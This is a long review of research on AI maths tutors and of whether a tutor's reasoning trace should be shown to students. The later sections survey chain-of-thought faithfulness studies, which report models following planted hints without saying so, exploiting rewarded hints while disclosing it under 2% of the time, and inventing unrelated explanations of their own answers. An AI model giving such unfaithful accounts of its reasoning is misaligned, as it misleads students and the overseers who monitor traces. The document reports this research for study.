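Students' recovery after mistakes may be partly due to the hints available before they answered, not just the walkthrough that came afterward. Oreopoulos and colleagues estimated the hints' contribution. Under the mastery rule, 31.2% of AI students got their first two questions right, against 24.5% of the others. Only 43.4% of the AI students had used the hint button by then, so if hints produced the whole difference, they raised each user's chance of success by about 15.6 points. Among AI students who got question 1 wrong, 19.4% used the button on question 2, so hints would account for 0.194 × 15.6, or about 3 points, of the AI group's 4.3-point advantage at that stage. That would leave little for the walkthrough to explain. After a mistake on question 2, the advantage was 9.4 points, and about 6 of them remained after the researchers' most pessimistic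 correction. The walkthrough probably helped, but these comparisons cover only students who made a mistake, and the tutor had already affected which students did.

The effect of the mastery rule on its own also suggests that success during practice can be a misleading measure of learning. Among students without AI, the rule raised the share who got three right in a row on the first exercise by 29 percentage points and added nearly 7 minutes of work, but students under the rule did no better a week later than those without it.

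*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, a 2025 report by Eedi and Google, describes an earlier British trial that compared conversation with a weaker kind of fixed help. Eedi, which runs a maths practice platform, and Google tested LearnLM, a family of models Google trained for teaching, on 165 secondary-school students. Students who got a question wrong received either a pre-written hint or a chat. In some chats a human tutor wrote the messages. In others LearnLM drafted them and a human tutor approved or edited each one before the student saw it. The tutors sent about three-quarters of the drafts with little or no change. On new problems from the next topic, students succeeded 66% of the time after LearnLM's help, 61% after help from a human tutor alone and 56% after the fixed hints.

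These figures favour guided conversation over fixed help, but that help was a hint rather than a complete solution, so they do not show that questions work better than a worked example. With 165 students, the gap between LearnLM and the human tutors could easily be chance. And because a person supervised the model's exchanges with every student, the trial cannot show how an unsupervised tutor would have done.

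### When to release the help

If students learn more by trying first, delaying their access to an AI tutor might help. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, tested this with 334 university students in a Berlin laboratory. Everyone had 25 minutes to study seven pages of an economics textbook and then took a multiple-choice test without help. One group had only the text, another could question a GPT-4 tutor throughout, and a third had to read alone for 10 minutes before using the tutor. The researchers had predicted that the delay would improve learning.

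The students with unrestricted access scored 0.34 standard deviations above the text-only group. Those who had to wait scored 0.13 above it, a difference that could be chance. The gap of 0.21 between the two AI groups was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.066), so the experiment is better evidence that waiting doesn't bring the predicted benefit than that it does harm. Students who had waited sent many long questions as soon as the tutor became available, while those with free access used it a little at first and more as they went on. The benefits were concentrated among students who knew less at the start and those who reported less procrastination.

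These students were reading a text, so they had no problem to attempt and no homework answer to copy. Fischer and colleagues also delayed help for a set time, rather than until a student had tried something. A student who gets stuck in the second minute gains little from staying stuck for eight more. The result is a reason to release steps based on what the student has done, as NUMI does, rather than on a timer.

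The proof-writing tool gives students feedback only after they make an attempt. Chen and colleagues offered it and a chatbot, both part of a system called GPTutor, to students in a discrete mathematics course at an American university. The chatbot was instructed to ask questions and give partial hints without direct answers, and it did so in all 80 conversations that two people checked. In total, 148 students took part, and the researchers randomly chose which of them would get access after the first midterm exam and which after the second.

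Students with early access scored about 2.7 points higher on the next two homework assignments, after adjustment for earlier homework. The two groups did not differ detectably on the exams, which they took without the system's help. The system therefore produced a milder form of the pattern from Turkey, even though it never gave direct answers in the sample.

Chen and colleagues found that students who used the chatbot more between the second and third midterms went on to get lower exam scores, even after adjustment for their previous exam and their confidence in their own ability. Heavier use of the proof-review tool had no such link. This fits the idea that commenting on a student's own attempt is safer than chatting. But students chose how much to use each part, and those who were already struggling used both more. The adjustment may not have removed that difference, and Chen and colleagues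 say the result does not show that chatbot use lowers scores. Some students in their logs kept asking for solutions despite the instructions.

### Effort, frustration and low use

A tutor that won't give the answer has to keep the student's attention another way. News Anyway, a news site, reports a University of Cambridge experiment on how such tutoring feels. Megan Ennion and her colleagues gave 149 students aged 16 to 18, all from one English sixth-form college, problems harder than anything on their syllabus. Each student had help from a human tutor, Khan Academy's Khanmigo Lite, or a web search engine with its AI features switched off. Neither the human tutors nor Khanmigo Lite were supposed to give answers.

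After two 20-minute rounds, 5.8% of the students with a human tutor said they felt stressed, compared with 19.2% of those with Khanmigo Lite and 32% of those searching the web. By the end, students with the AI reported putting in more effort than those with a human tutor. Between rounds, students' ratings of how hard the problems were fell by 0.39 points on a five-point scale with a human tutor and by 0.16 with the AI, about the same as with web search. Ennion suggests that a chatbot is worse than a teacher at recognizing confusion and frustration, so it keeps students working without removing what blocks them. The experiment measured feelings and effort in one session, not learning, so it doesn't show whether the extra effort was useful or wasted.

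Other students avoid the effort. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that GPT Tutor may have produced no learning gain in Turkey because students lost interest once they realised it would not give them answers. NUMI's designers expected resistance and wrote separate responses for frustration, swearing, demands for the answer and calm requests to move on. Even in a supervised class, only 42% of the students who had both the tutor and the mastery rule typed any substantive message about mathematics, so a tutor that relied on typed explanations would have received nothing useful from the rest. Most of the help came through buttons and through walkthroughs that opened automatically after a mistake.

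Outside experiments, many students hardly use such software. In *Same researcher, opposite results*, Barshay (2026) gives a rule of thumb that only about 5% of students use an educational program as much as its makers recommend. She describes a study of 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona who had access to Goblins, a site where an AI tutor gives step-by-step help. Half of them solved at least two problems a week, which is high for this kind of product, but only 6% used it for half an hour a week. The students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations above similar students who used it less or not at all, though they may have been more motivated.

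Barshay's article also describes an experiment in which an AI assistant reduced students' engagement and lowered their grades. Jing Liu of the University of Maryland randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add the university's own assistant to their classes in the autumn of 2025, while the other 15 taught the same courses without it. With only 30 professors, a few unusual classes could affect the comparison considerably, and the experiment didn't test whether an assistant should hold back its steps. Still, its evidence comes from whole courses, whereas the most encouraging results for guided tutoring come from a single class period or from a trial in which a person checked every message.

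### What official guidance asks of products

*Generative AI: product safety standards*, which the UK Department for Education updated in January 2026, says that products for learners should disclose information progressively by default. They should seek input from the learner, and offer hints or partial steps before a full solution.

This default is easier to defend as a protection against copying than as a proven way to raise learning. The Turkish experiment gives a reason to avoid providing full answers on request, and NUMI gives weaker evidence that guiding a student through the steps helps more than only displaying them. Neither experiment compared one required attempt with several, or a solution released after two hints with one that never appears, so a developer choosing the number of hints has to guess.

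A standard for school products also covers only some of the tools students use. In Turkey, a teacher and a member of staff in each AI class made sure nobody opened another website. But a student at home who gets tired of being asked how long each leg takes can paste the car problem into an ordinary chatbot and get all the steps in seconds.

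## The case for hiding the raw reasoning and showing a separate explanation

Whether a tutor shows its steps early or late, someone has to decide what text students will see. The third position is that a tutor should write its explanation separately from its reasoning trace, because the trace helps the model reach an answer and the explanation is meant for a learner. Similarly, a teacher might try a problem on scrap paper before a lesson without handing out that paper to the class.

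*State over Tokens* (2025) gives this view some theoretical support. It argues that the text a reasoning model writes is an important part of the process that leads to the answer, but not a faithful explanation of that process. The same text may also be poorly suited to both helping students and monitoring the model. OpenAI left o1's trace untrained on user preferences so that it could monitor the model, and a company that rewarded its model for traces that students liked would lose that benefit.

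### Why a trace makes poor reading

The car problem needs three lines of working, but a raw reasoning trace can be much longer. *Learning to Reason* (2025) reports that across a large collection of mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1's responses, including traces, averaged about 15,500 tokens, or perhaps 10,000 words, while gpt-oss-120b's averaged about 3,500 tokens. Other tasks produce shorter traces. In one experiment in *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a way to assess reasoning, the average ranged from 30 sentences for gpt-oss-120b to 124 for DeepSeek-R1. School homework would often need less than that, but even 30 sentences is a lot for a student to read about a problem with three lines of working.

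Raw reasoning can be long and repetitive. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) examined 84,396 traces from 12 openly available models working on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They counted a sentence as redundant if a separate program measured its meaning as nearly the same as that of an earlier sentence. DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking and QwQ-32B averaged 3,783 to 4,767 tokens per trace, with frequent changes of direction and 16–31% of sentences redundant. Google's Gemma-3-12B averaged only 686 tokens, so the problem is much greater for some models than for others.

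A trace can also use mathematics the student hasn't learned. To find the lowest value of *x*² − 6*x* + 11, a model may differentiate, set 2*x* − 6 to zero, and get *x* = 3 and a lowest value of 2. A fourteen-year-old who has never seen calculus can instead rewrite the expression as (*x* − 3)² + 2 and notice that a square is never negative. Training mostly rewards a correct final answer, as Roytburg and colleagues point out, so it does little to steer the model toward the second method.

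The trace can also reveal what a tutor is supposed to withhold while students try a problem themselves. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (2026) defines pedagogical leakage as the unauthorised disclosure of an answer or a decisive calculation, or guidance so narrow that the learner no longer constructs the key step herself. In the car problem, "the journey takes 3 hours" could leak as much as "40 km/h". Some tutors write this kind of material in private. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (2026) describes a tutor that uses a separate "reason" field before each reply to plan how to guide the student without disclosing the answer. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025), a model trained as a tutor used its hidden text to solve the problem or to plan how to explain a student's mistake.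 Showing students such a plan would defeat its purpose. This is a good reason to hide the trace while the student is still working, but it no longer applies once the tutor has released the full solution.

*Auditable Release Control* proposes building the separation into the software. One component selects a teaching move, such as asking for the time of the first leg. A gate then determines whether the student may receive any protected information, and a third component writes the sentence she reads.

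### Readers' ratings of four kinds of trace

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) provide the most direct evidence that raw traces are hard to follow, in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*. Their questions give a short list of dated facts about a person and ask what was true at the same time as something else. For these questions they prepared four kinds of text: raw traces from DeepSeek-R1, summaries of those traces in under 100 words, explanations written afterwards from the trace and answer, and short correct traces that an ordinary program built by extracting the relevant facts. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries and explanations.

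They then recruited 100 American adults online, 25 for each kind of text. Each person read five examples and rated them from 1 to 5, then rated how demanding and frustrating the task was.

| Average rating, 1 to 5 | Raw trace | Summary | Later explanation | Program-built trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| No major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
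| Consistent with the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mentally demanding | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustrating | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

Raw traces ranked last on every measure of clarity, by statistically significant margins. The workload figures are harder to interpret. Bhambri and colleagues call all the figures medians, but 25 whole-number ratings can't have a median of 4.65, so these are probably means. They also found no statistically significant difference in mental demand between raw traces and either summaries or explanations, which is hard to reconcile with gaps this large.

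In the other half of the study, Bhambri and colleagues tested which texts were most useful for training. They fine-tuned four small language models (trained them further) on each kind of text together with correct answers. Three of the four became most accurate after training on the raw traces, and the program-built traces that people found clearest were among the least useful. Bhambri and colleagues conclude from this mismatch that developers should use traces only to improve the model, and should work separately on explanations for users.

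The ratings support that conclusion better than the training results do. A small model's success in learning from DeepSeek-R1's rambling is weak evidence about whether DeepSeek-R1 itself needs to ramble. But the ratings have limits too. Participants rated whether they felt they could follow a text, and were not tested on what they had understood. Only 5–10% of them were aged 18 to 25, and none were schoolchildren. The questions also needed just one or two facts, which makes any long text look excessive. For a hard geometry proof, a 100-word summary might leave out a step the student needs.

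### Unfamiliar methods and steps without reasons

A separate explanation isn't necessarily a good one. *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (Feng, Tian and Zhao, 2026) describes AITutor, a tablet app for Chinese students preparing for the Zhongkao, the entrance exam for senior high school. A student photographs a problem and gets a written solution. Five people of about that age tried the first prototype and lost trust in it after seeing two solutions that used topics outside the junior-high syllabus. One introduced the cotangent in a problem about the projection of a cube, and the other used vectors in coordinate geometry. The students mainly doubted whether they could use these methods at school, where a correct method from outside the syllabus may earn no marks for working.

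The solutions also gave too few reasons. Feng and colleagues describe the steps as "procedurally dense but conceptually thin", since students saw many steps without seeing why the tutor had chosen the important one. A solution to the quadratic above might go from *x*² − 6*x* + 11 to (*x* − 3)² − 9 + 11 and then to (*x* − 3)² + 2. Each line is correct, but a student who doesn't know why completing the square is useful there has only learned to copy the lines. The designers responded by having the model explain what each step does, what justifies it and what it makes possible next. They also instructed the model to keep to the junior-high syllabus.

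Twelve students then used the revised app at home for 12 days. The instruction didn't always work. One student stopped reading when she saw a high-school method she hadn't learned. Students could ask about a confusing step, but they opened that feature after only 14 of 140 results. One said she gave up on problems that were too hard because she wasn't used to typing out her question again. So students won't reliably ask for the missing reason.

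Others looked at the final answer first and used it to decide what to read. One student's answer to a function-graph problem didn't match the final answer, and comparing the two helped her find an arithmetic slip in an otherwise correct method. Students often complained about the wait, during which a visible trace would at least have given them something to look at. Solutions took 32 seconds on average, and some students switched to something else after 20 or 30 seconds without useful text.

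These findings come from a study in which an app's designers tested it with a few students. The study looked at written solutions and didn't measure learning. The findings add to the case for separate explanations because they identify requirements, such as staying within the syllabus and giving reasons, that a raw trace would meet only by chance.

### The precedent of computer algebra

Students have long used software that computes an answer by one method and explains it by another. Wolfram, which makes the computer algebra system Mathematica and the question-answering site Wolfram|Alpha, says in its documentation that its mathematical algorithms almost always use methods very different from hand calculation. For example, the system factors a polynomial such as *x*¹⁵ − 1 by first working with remainders after division by a prime such as 17, then using advanced algebra to extend the result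 to ordinary whole numbers.

One way to find an integral is to work out the most general form the answer could take, differentiate it and match the unknown coefficients. For *x*e*ˣ*, that form is (*ax* + *b*)e*ˣ*. Its derivative is (*ax* + *a* + *b*)e*ˣ*, which equals *x*e*ˣ* only if *a* = 1 and *b* = −1, so the answer is (*x* − 1)e*ˣ* plus a constant. A calculus student would more likely integrate by parts, writing *x*e*ˣ* − ∫e*ˣ*d*x*, and get the same answer.

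Wolfram (2017) explains why Wolfram|Alpha's step-by-step solutions don't simply trace the algorithm that finds the answer. Tracing would work for most first derivatives, which the software finds much as people do, by repeatedly applying a table of rules. It would be useless for an integral that the software solved with methods nobody would carry out by hand. The step-by-step feature therefore looks for substitutions and integrates by parts, as a person would, and a team of PhDs reviews the solutions for accuracy, readability and teaching value. Wolfram|Alpha's *Online Integral Calculator* tells users that the steps come from completely different techniques from those that compute the integral.

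Software can also use the same method to solve a problem and explain the solution. Rubi, an integration program, solves problems by applying written rules, and it can display the rules it used and the intermediate results. These steps are both valid and faithful to how it solved the problem, because its designers chose a method that people can read.

Wolfram's system shows that an explanation can be useful without being a record of how the answer was found, but a language model lacks one of that system's safeguards. Wolfram's hand-style algorithms work out the integral a second way, so agreement between the two results is evidence that both are right. A language model asked to explain why the car averages 40 km/h may already have the 40 in its input and can produce steps to fit it. *Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors* (2026) raises the concern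 that a tutor's explanation can look sound while depending on an answer stored elsewhere in the tutor's input.

### When a student needs a faithful account

Critics object that a separately written explanation is unfaithful by design, because it is presented as the reasoning behind the answer when it is not. How much this matters depends on why the student wants the steps.

A student who wants to learn a method needs only valid steps that she can carry out, as in a worked example. The reasons that Feng and colleagues found missing are also facts about mathematics. Completing the square helps because it leaves *x* in one place, inside a square that can't be negative. This is true even if the tutor used calculus to get its answer of 2. The explanation becomes dishonest only if the tutor adds "this is how I solved it", which it can avoid by saying "here is a way to do this by hand" instead.

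Deciding whether to trust an answer is harder. A student who can check every step needs only valid steps, and *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) suggests that layout affects how well people check. In its experiment, 50 adults recruited in university classes judged GPT-5 solutions in six formats. Some solutions contained a single planted error. People identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time in plain step-by-step text, but only 57.1% of the time when the solution gave a plan and then carried it out, although that format won the vote for overall favourite by 13 to 11. Plain text also produced fewer false alarms on correct solutions than a format that splits the problem into subproblems (7.7% against 20.8%), but each person judged each format only once, so the difference is about two people against five.

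Nobody in that experiment needed to know how GPT-5 had reached its answers, because the planted errors were visible in the text. But a student who can't check the steps has to rely on the tutor, and it would help her to know if it guessed, copied 40 from an answer key, or got 45 the first time. She could learn this only from a faithful account. Still, a record of how often the tutor has been right on similar problems might be more useful than any account of its reasoning for judging its next answer.

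A student may instead want to see how a solver searches for a method. A staged false start, like the teacher's pretended 45, is enough for practice, but only a faithful record shows how this particular model searches, and that record may not be worth imitating. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) breaks down traces from current open models on research-level problems. DeepSeek V4 Pro used 18,599 tokens on a problem it got right. It used 94,254, the length of a book, on one it got wrong, mostly to pursue particular lines of calculation. In correct traces, a larger share of the tokens went to other work, such as exploring and verifying. For Kimi K2.6, that share was 80% when the answer was correct and 41% when it was wrong. Exploring and verifying more looks like good advice for students too, although the two DeepSeek traces are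 for different problems, so their difference in length may only mean that one problem was harder. A teacher could give that advice in a sentence without showing students the trace.

The case for showing faithful steps is strongest when a tutor marks a student's work wrong. If she made a real mistake, she needs a true statement about her own working, and how the tutor got 40 km/h doesn't matter. But suppose she correctly writes that the car covers 120 km in 180 minutes, an average of 2/3 km per minute. A tutor that compares her number with the 40 in its answer key may mark her wrong. If she asks why, it may say that she didn't define average speed, which is true but wasn't the reason. She adds the definition and is marked wrong again. She needs to know that the tutor compared 2/3 with 40 so that she can convert the units or appeal.

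Developers could meet that need without showing a trace if the marking software records and prints the comparison or rule that produced the mark. *Auditable Release Control* describes a similar log for a different decision, whether to release an answer, so that someone can replay the decision later. When a mark counts towards a grade, a log is also safer than asking the model to explain the mark. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the traces of three reasoning models, over 45,000 samples in all. The hints reliably changed the answers, so traces do affect what a model concludes. But when asked about this influence, the models made up unrelated explanations.

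### What a tidy explanation leaves out

That experiment gives some support to showing raw traces. A trace helps produce the answer, whereas an explanation written afterwards may have no connection to it. Tidying a trace also removes the signs of doubt. A student who sees a trace reach 45, then 40, then 45 again before settling on 40 has a reason to be careful that a clean three-line solution would not give her. She may also conclude from the clean solution that competent people never go wrong, and that her own false starts mean she is bad at mathematics.

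Some of what looks like clutter in a trace may also be useful. Roytburg and colleagues had two small language models finish problems from partial traces, cut off at various points. DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking and QwQ-32B, which write long, repetitive traces, were among the four most helpful of the 12 models. The concise gpt-oss-120b was the most accurate model but ranked 11th for helpfulness. The rankings stayed broadly similar when the researchers excluded partial traces that already contained the correct answer. A strong solver can skip steps that a weaker reader needs, and a summary may skip them too. But these results may not apply to students, who can get bored or lose their place in a 4,000-token trace. People in the study by Bhambri and colleagues found the long traces frustrating.

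The choice needn't be between a raw trace and a polished solution. Felder (2025), in *ReTrace*, built a system that reorganises a trace into interactive diagrams, and in a controlled study people understood the reasoning more accurately this way, and with less effort by their own account, than from the raw text. This keeps the abandoned attempts while making them easier to find, although it can't make a trace more faithful than it was. (Researchers have also compared full traces with summaries for their effect on trust.)

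An explanation can also show how uncertain the answer is. The tutor could solve the car problem five times and report that four attempts gave 40 km/h and one gave 45. This count would be true and students could read it quickly, though agreement isn't proof, since a model can make the same mistake five times. One similar format that Lim and colleagues tested showed the solution most attempts agreed on, along with an agreement score, but none of the 50 participants chose it as their favourite.

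## How often displayed reasoning misstates what produced the answer

A student may be able to check that a tutor's solution is valid, but she can't tell from reading it whether the tutor reached its answer that way. Researchers test this by adding a cue to the question and seeing whether the steps mention it, or by altering the steps and seeing whether the answer changes. These tests have not produced a single rate. For one model, DeepSeek-R1, the share of reasoning traces that mention a cue has ranged from under 2% to almost 95%, depending on the cue and on how the researchers counted. The experiments tested models, not students, and most used multiple-choice questions.

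### The hint test

Suppose the car problem is multiple choice, with the options 40, 45, 50 and 90 km/h, and a model answers 40. A researcher asks again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is 45, and the model answers 45. The researcher counts the trace as faithful if it reads "the professor says 45, so I'll go with that". She counts it as unfaithful if it reads "the mean of 30 and 60 is 45", because the model chose 40 before she mentioned the professor.

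Suppose she does this with 100 questions. After seeing the cue, the model repeats its first answer on 70 of them, switches to the cued answer on 20, and switches to some other answer on 10. Only the 20 switches to the cued answer count toward the faithfulness rate. If 12 of those traces mention the professor, the rate is 12/20, or 60%. The other eight traces are 40% of the switches to the cued answer but only 8% of all the answers.

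Some of those 20 switches may have had nothing to do with the professor. Ten other answers moved to the two remaining options, about five to each, so perhaps five of the 20 would have moved to the cued option by chance. If the cue is absent from all five of those traces, it appears in the traces for 12 of the 15 switches it caused, and the rate is 80% instead of 60%.

The test also covers only the influence the researcher planted. As Barez and colleagues point out, a high rate doesn't guarantee that the other steps affected the answer, or that the trace includes everything else that did.

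### Cutting and corrupting the steps

A second group of tests alters the steps while keeping the question the same. A researcher might stop the trace for the car problem after "the first leg takes 2 hours" and ask the model for an answer. If it can already give 40, it didn't need the remaining steps. She might instead change the 2 to a 3 and see whether the final answer reflects the error.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues introduced several tests of how much a model's answer depends on its displayed reasoning. They cut off the reasoning of Claude models, inserted mistakes into it and reworded it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that this dependence varied considerably from task to task.

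These tests can understate or overstate how much a step contributes to the answer. Barez and colleagues describe a model that still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after the experimenters deleted the line "144 = 12 × 12" from its explanation. The model might have memorised the fact, calculated the root or recognised a similar problem from its training, and if one of these routes fails, another can take over. A step could therefore contribute to the answer even if removing it changes nothing. A test could also exaggerate a step's importance, because an edited trace may look unlike anything the model would write, and that strangeness could itself change the answer.

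The hint test checks whether the steps mention a known influence, while corrupting the steps checks whether the answer depends on them. For example, steps that conclude "the mean is 45" might lead the model to answer 45 but omit the professor's hint that prompted them.

### Results from 2023 to 2025

The hint test goes back to Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they put the correct multiple-choice option in the same position throughout a prompt. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong choices and never mentioned the position. A forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, explains that the researchers compared similar questions that differed in one biasing feature, and that the answers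 changed with that feature although none of the traces mentioned it.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in about 39%. Reasoning traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. The same researchers trained models in a setting where exploiting a hint earned a higher score. Young reports that the models learned to exploit the hints but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

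Other tests of DeepSeek-R1 gave very different figures. Barez and colleagues cite work by Chua and Evans in which it mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which was not trained to reason at length. Training a model to write traces therefore seems to make it more open about hints. But in a study of 445 logic puzzles by Cornish and Rogers, which Young describes, R1 mentioned 94.6% of the harmful hints and fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. For a tutor, the second figure is the more worrying, since an answer key is a helpful hint. (Researchers have audited tutors that hold a key separately.)

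Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful steps without planting hints. They found models that made a mistake in the working and then used the correct value without saying so, as with the triangle whose third side changed from 16 to 13. On problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates, models sometimes made nonsensical leaps and still reached the right answer. Such cases were a fairly small share of all responses, but they show that unfaithful reasoning occurs under ordinary conditions. Unlike missing hints, these faults are sometimes visible to a careful reader.

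### Twelve open models in 2026

Young, at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, extended the Anthropic experiment to 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. The 498 questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects from undergraduate to professional level, and from a set of graduate-level science questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Young used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to classify whether the reasoning in each trace openly relied on the hint.

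| Cue added to the question | Switches to the cued answer | Traces that mention the cue |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer as the key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

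Overall, 69.7% of the traces mentioned the cue. The 3,115 that didn't mention it were about 10% of the 29,880 runs with these five cues, because in most runs the model didn't switch to the cued answer. A sixth cue, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, produced too few switches for Young to include it in this comparison.

The displayed reasoning was most likely to disclose cues that involved breaking or gaming the rules and least likely to disclose cues that applied social pressure. This is a concern for tutoring, where the pressure usually comes from a student who is sure she is right.

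The rate for the professor, however, depends heavily on how the traces are judged. Young also tried a second method, which searched for telltale phrases and then passed unclear cases to three other models. It put the professor's rate at 97.3%, the highest of the five instead of the second lowest. The likely reason is that any trace containing "the professor believes" passed the phrase search, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 checked whether the argument depended on the professor. A trace that mentions him but argues for 45 on other grounds could pass the phrase search and fail Claude Sonnet 4's check. The second method also raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

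Young measured a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the 39% in the Anthropic study. He offers three possible reasons: his hints were more explicit, the version of the model may have changed, and his judge accepted a wider range of wording. These differences make it risky to compare rates across experiments. Comparisons within Young's experiment are safer because he gave all 12 models the same questions and hints. Their rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The number of parameters a model uses for each token, a rough measure of its size, hardly predicted its rate.

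### Influences that appear in the trace but not in the reply

When a tutor hides its trace, the student sees only the reply. Young's second paper on the same models and questions, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), examined 10,506 cases in which a model had given the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young searched the trace and the reply separately for words connected with the hint. Such words appeared in both in 32.4% of cases, only in the trace in 55.4%, only in the reply in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%.

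The table shows these results beside the rates from the first paper. The two columns come from different methods, so their figures can't be meaningfully added.

| Model (developer) | Trace mentions the cue, by AI judge | Cue in trace but not in reply, by keyword |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (DeepSeek) | 89.9% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | 84.9% | 93.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think (AI2) | 81.0% | 88.3% |
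| Step-3.5-Flash (StepFun) | 75.3% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 74.8% | 23.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 (MiniMax) | 73.1% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B (Qwen) | 68.3% | 19.6% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B (Baidu) | 62.8% | 36.9% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B (NVIDIA) | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think (AI2) | 56.9% | 58.9% |
| QwQ-32B (Qwen) | 56.3% | 43.7% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash (ByteDance) | 39.7% | 32.6% |

Most of the figures above 80% in the last column reflect very short replies rather than concealment. The prompt asked the model to choose one option, and models such as GPT-OSS-120B usually replied with a single letter, which can't mention a hint. GPT-OSS-120B did this in 447 of its 452 cases with the grader hint. A tutor has to write an explanation, so these rates don't measure how often its written solutions would omit an influence.

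The keyword counts are also rough. The keywords for the cue about an earlier conversation included "consistent", which also appears in ordinary reasoning. That may be why the search found this cue in the trace alone in 72.2% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged that only 35.5% of traces relied on it.

DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-27B, which often did write out reasons, usually mentioned the hint in the reply. Mentioning it didn't stop them from following it, and R1 gave the professor's wrong answer on 328 of 498 questions. Young also read more than 60 cases himself, including one that shows what a student might face. On a question about diabetic patients and urinary catheters, R1's trace noted that high blood sugar encourages bacteria, which supports option B. Its reply defended option D, the hinted answer, by arguing that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine and so leave fewer mineral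 deposits, an argument that appears nowhere in the trace. Young doesn't estimate how often models invent an explanation like this rather than leave one out.

Replies almost never mentioned a hint that was missing from the trace. A company that hides the trace and shows only a written solution therefore removes some evidence of outside influence. In about one case in eight, neither text contained any such evidence.

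### How a model adds 36 and 59

The tests described so far examine only a model's inputs and outputs. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model's internal calculation using attribution graphs, which map how features inside the model contribute to its output. One of their examples was a simple sum, 36 + 59.

When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, it described the school method, in which one adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. But the researchers had found that the model used a mixture of calculation and something like a lookup table. According to Barez and colleagues, the model's description left out the lookup table completely.

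The description would still teach a child to add, but it would mislead her about how the tutor did it. Barez and colleagues classify hidden shortcuts like this as a loss of detail rather than a falsehood. That seems too lenient here, because the model described a specific procedure that doesn't match what the researchers saw.

This example is the most direct evidence available of a mismatch, because the researchers compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's description with the calculation itself and didn't have to infer the mismatch from a changed answer. But it covers only one sum on one model, which is now old. The model gave its description afterwards, when asked, so unlike a reasoning trace, the description couldn't have helped produce the 95. Jia and Mu (2026) observe in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* that this kind of internal tracing takes so much labour that researchers can apply it only to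 individual examples.

### Whether leaving something out makes the steps unfaithful

Barez and colleagues conclude that a trace should not count as an explanation of a model's answer unless someone has tested it. Their main reason is that language models are built to carry out many calculations at once, whereas a trace can describe only one step after another. When asked for 24 ÷ 3, a model may recall the answer, recognise 24 from the eight times table and perform a division, all in parallel. The trace would show only one method, which might be any of these or a long division that the model never did. They admit that much of the evidence for this mechanism comes from small models.

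The paper also raises the concern that researchers ignore the problem. Its first version, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), estimated that almost 25% of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model. The later version counts only papers whose methods or safety claims would fail if the traces were unfaithful, and finds 21.7%.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, start from the same fact about parallel calculation but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that a trace that has to compress a great deal of calculation into a few sentences will omit some influences, even if everything it includes is accurate. Such a trace would be classed as unfaithful under the hint test when it is only incomplete. They ran the test on three small models, from 3 to 8 billion parameters, and got the usual poor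 result: at least 80% of the relevant traces did not mention the hint. They then examined these failures in other ways.

First, they replaced the whole trace with three dots. If the answer changed, the trace must have influenced it. For the smallest Llama model, the answer changed for about 20–40% of the traces that had failed to mention the professor. For the other two models, the figure was mostly below 20%. Another method, which makes a model unlearn one step at a time, gave higher figures. At least half of the smallest model's traces that could be examined had a step that affected the answer. This test is lenient, since one such step is enough for the whole trace to pass.

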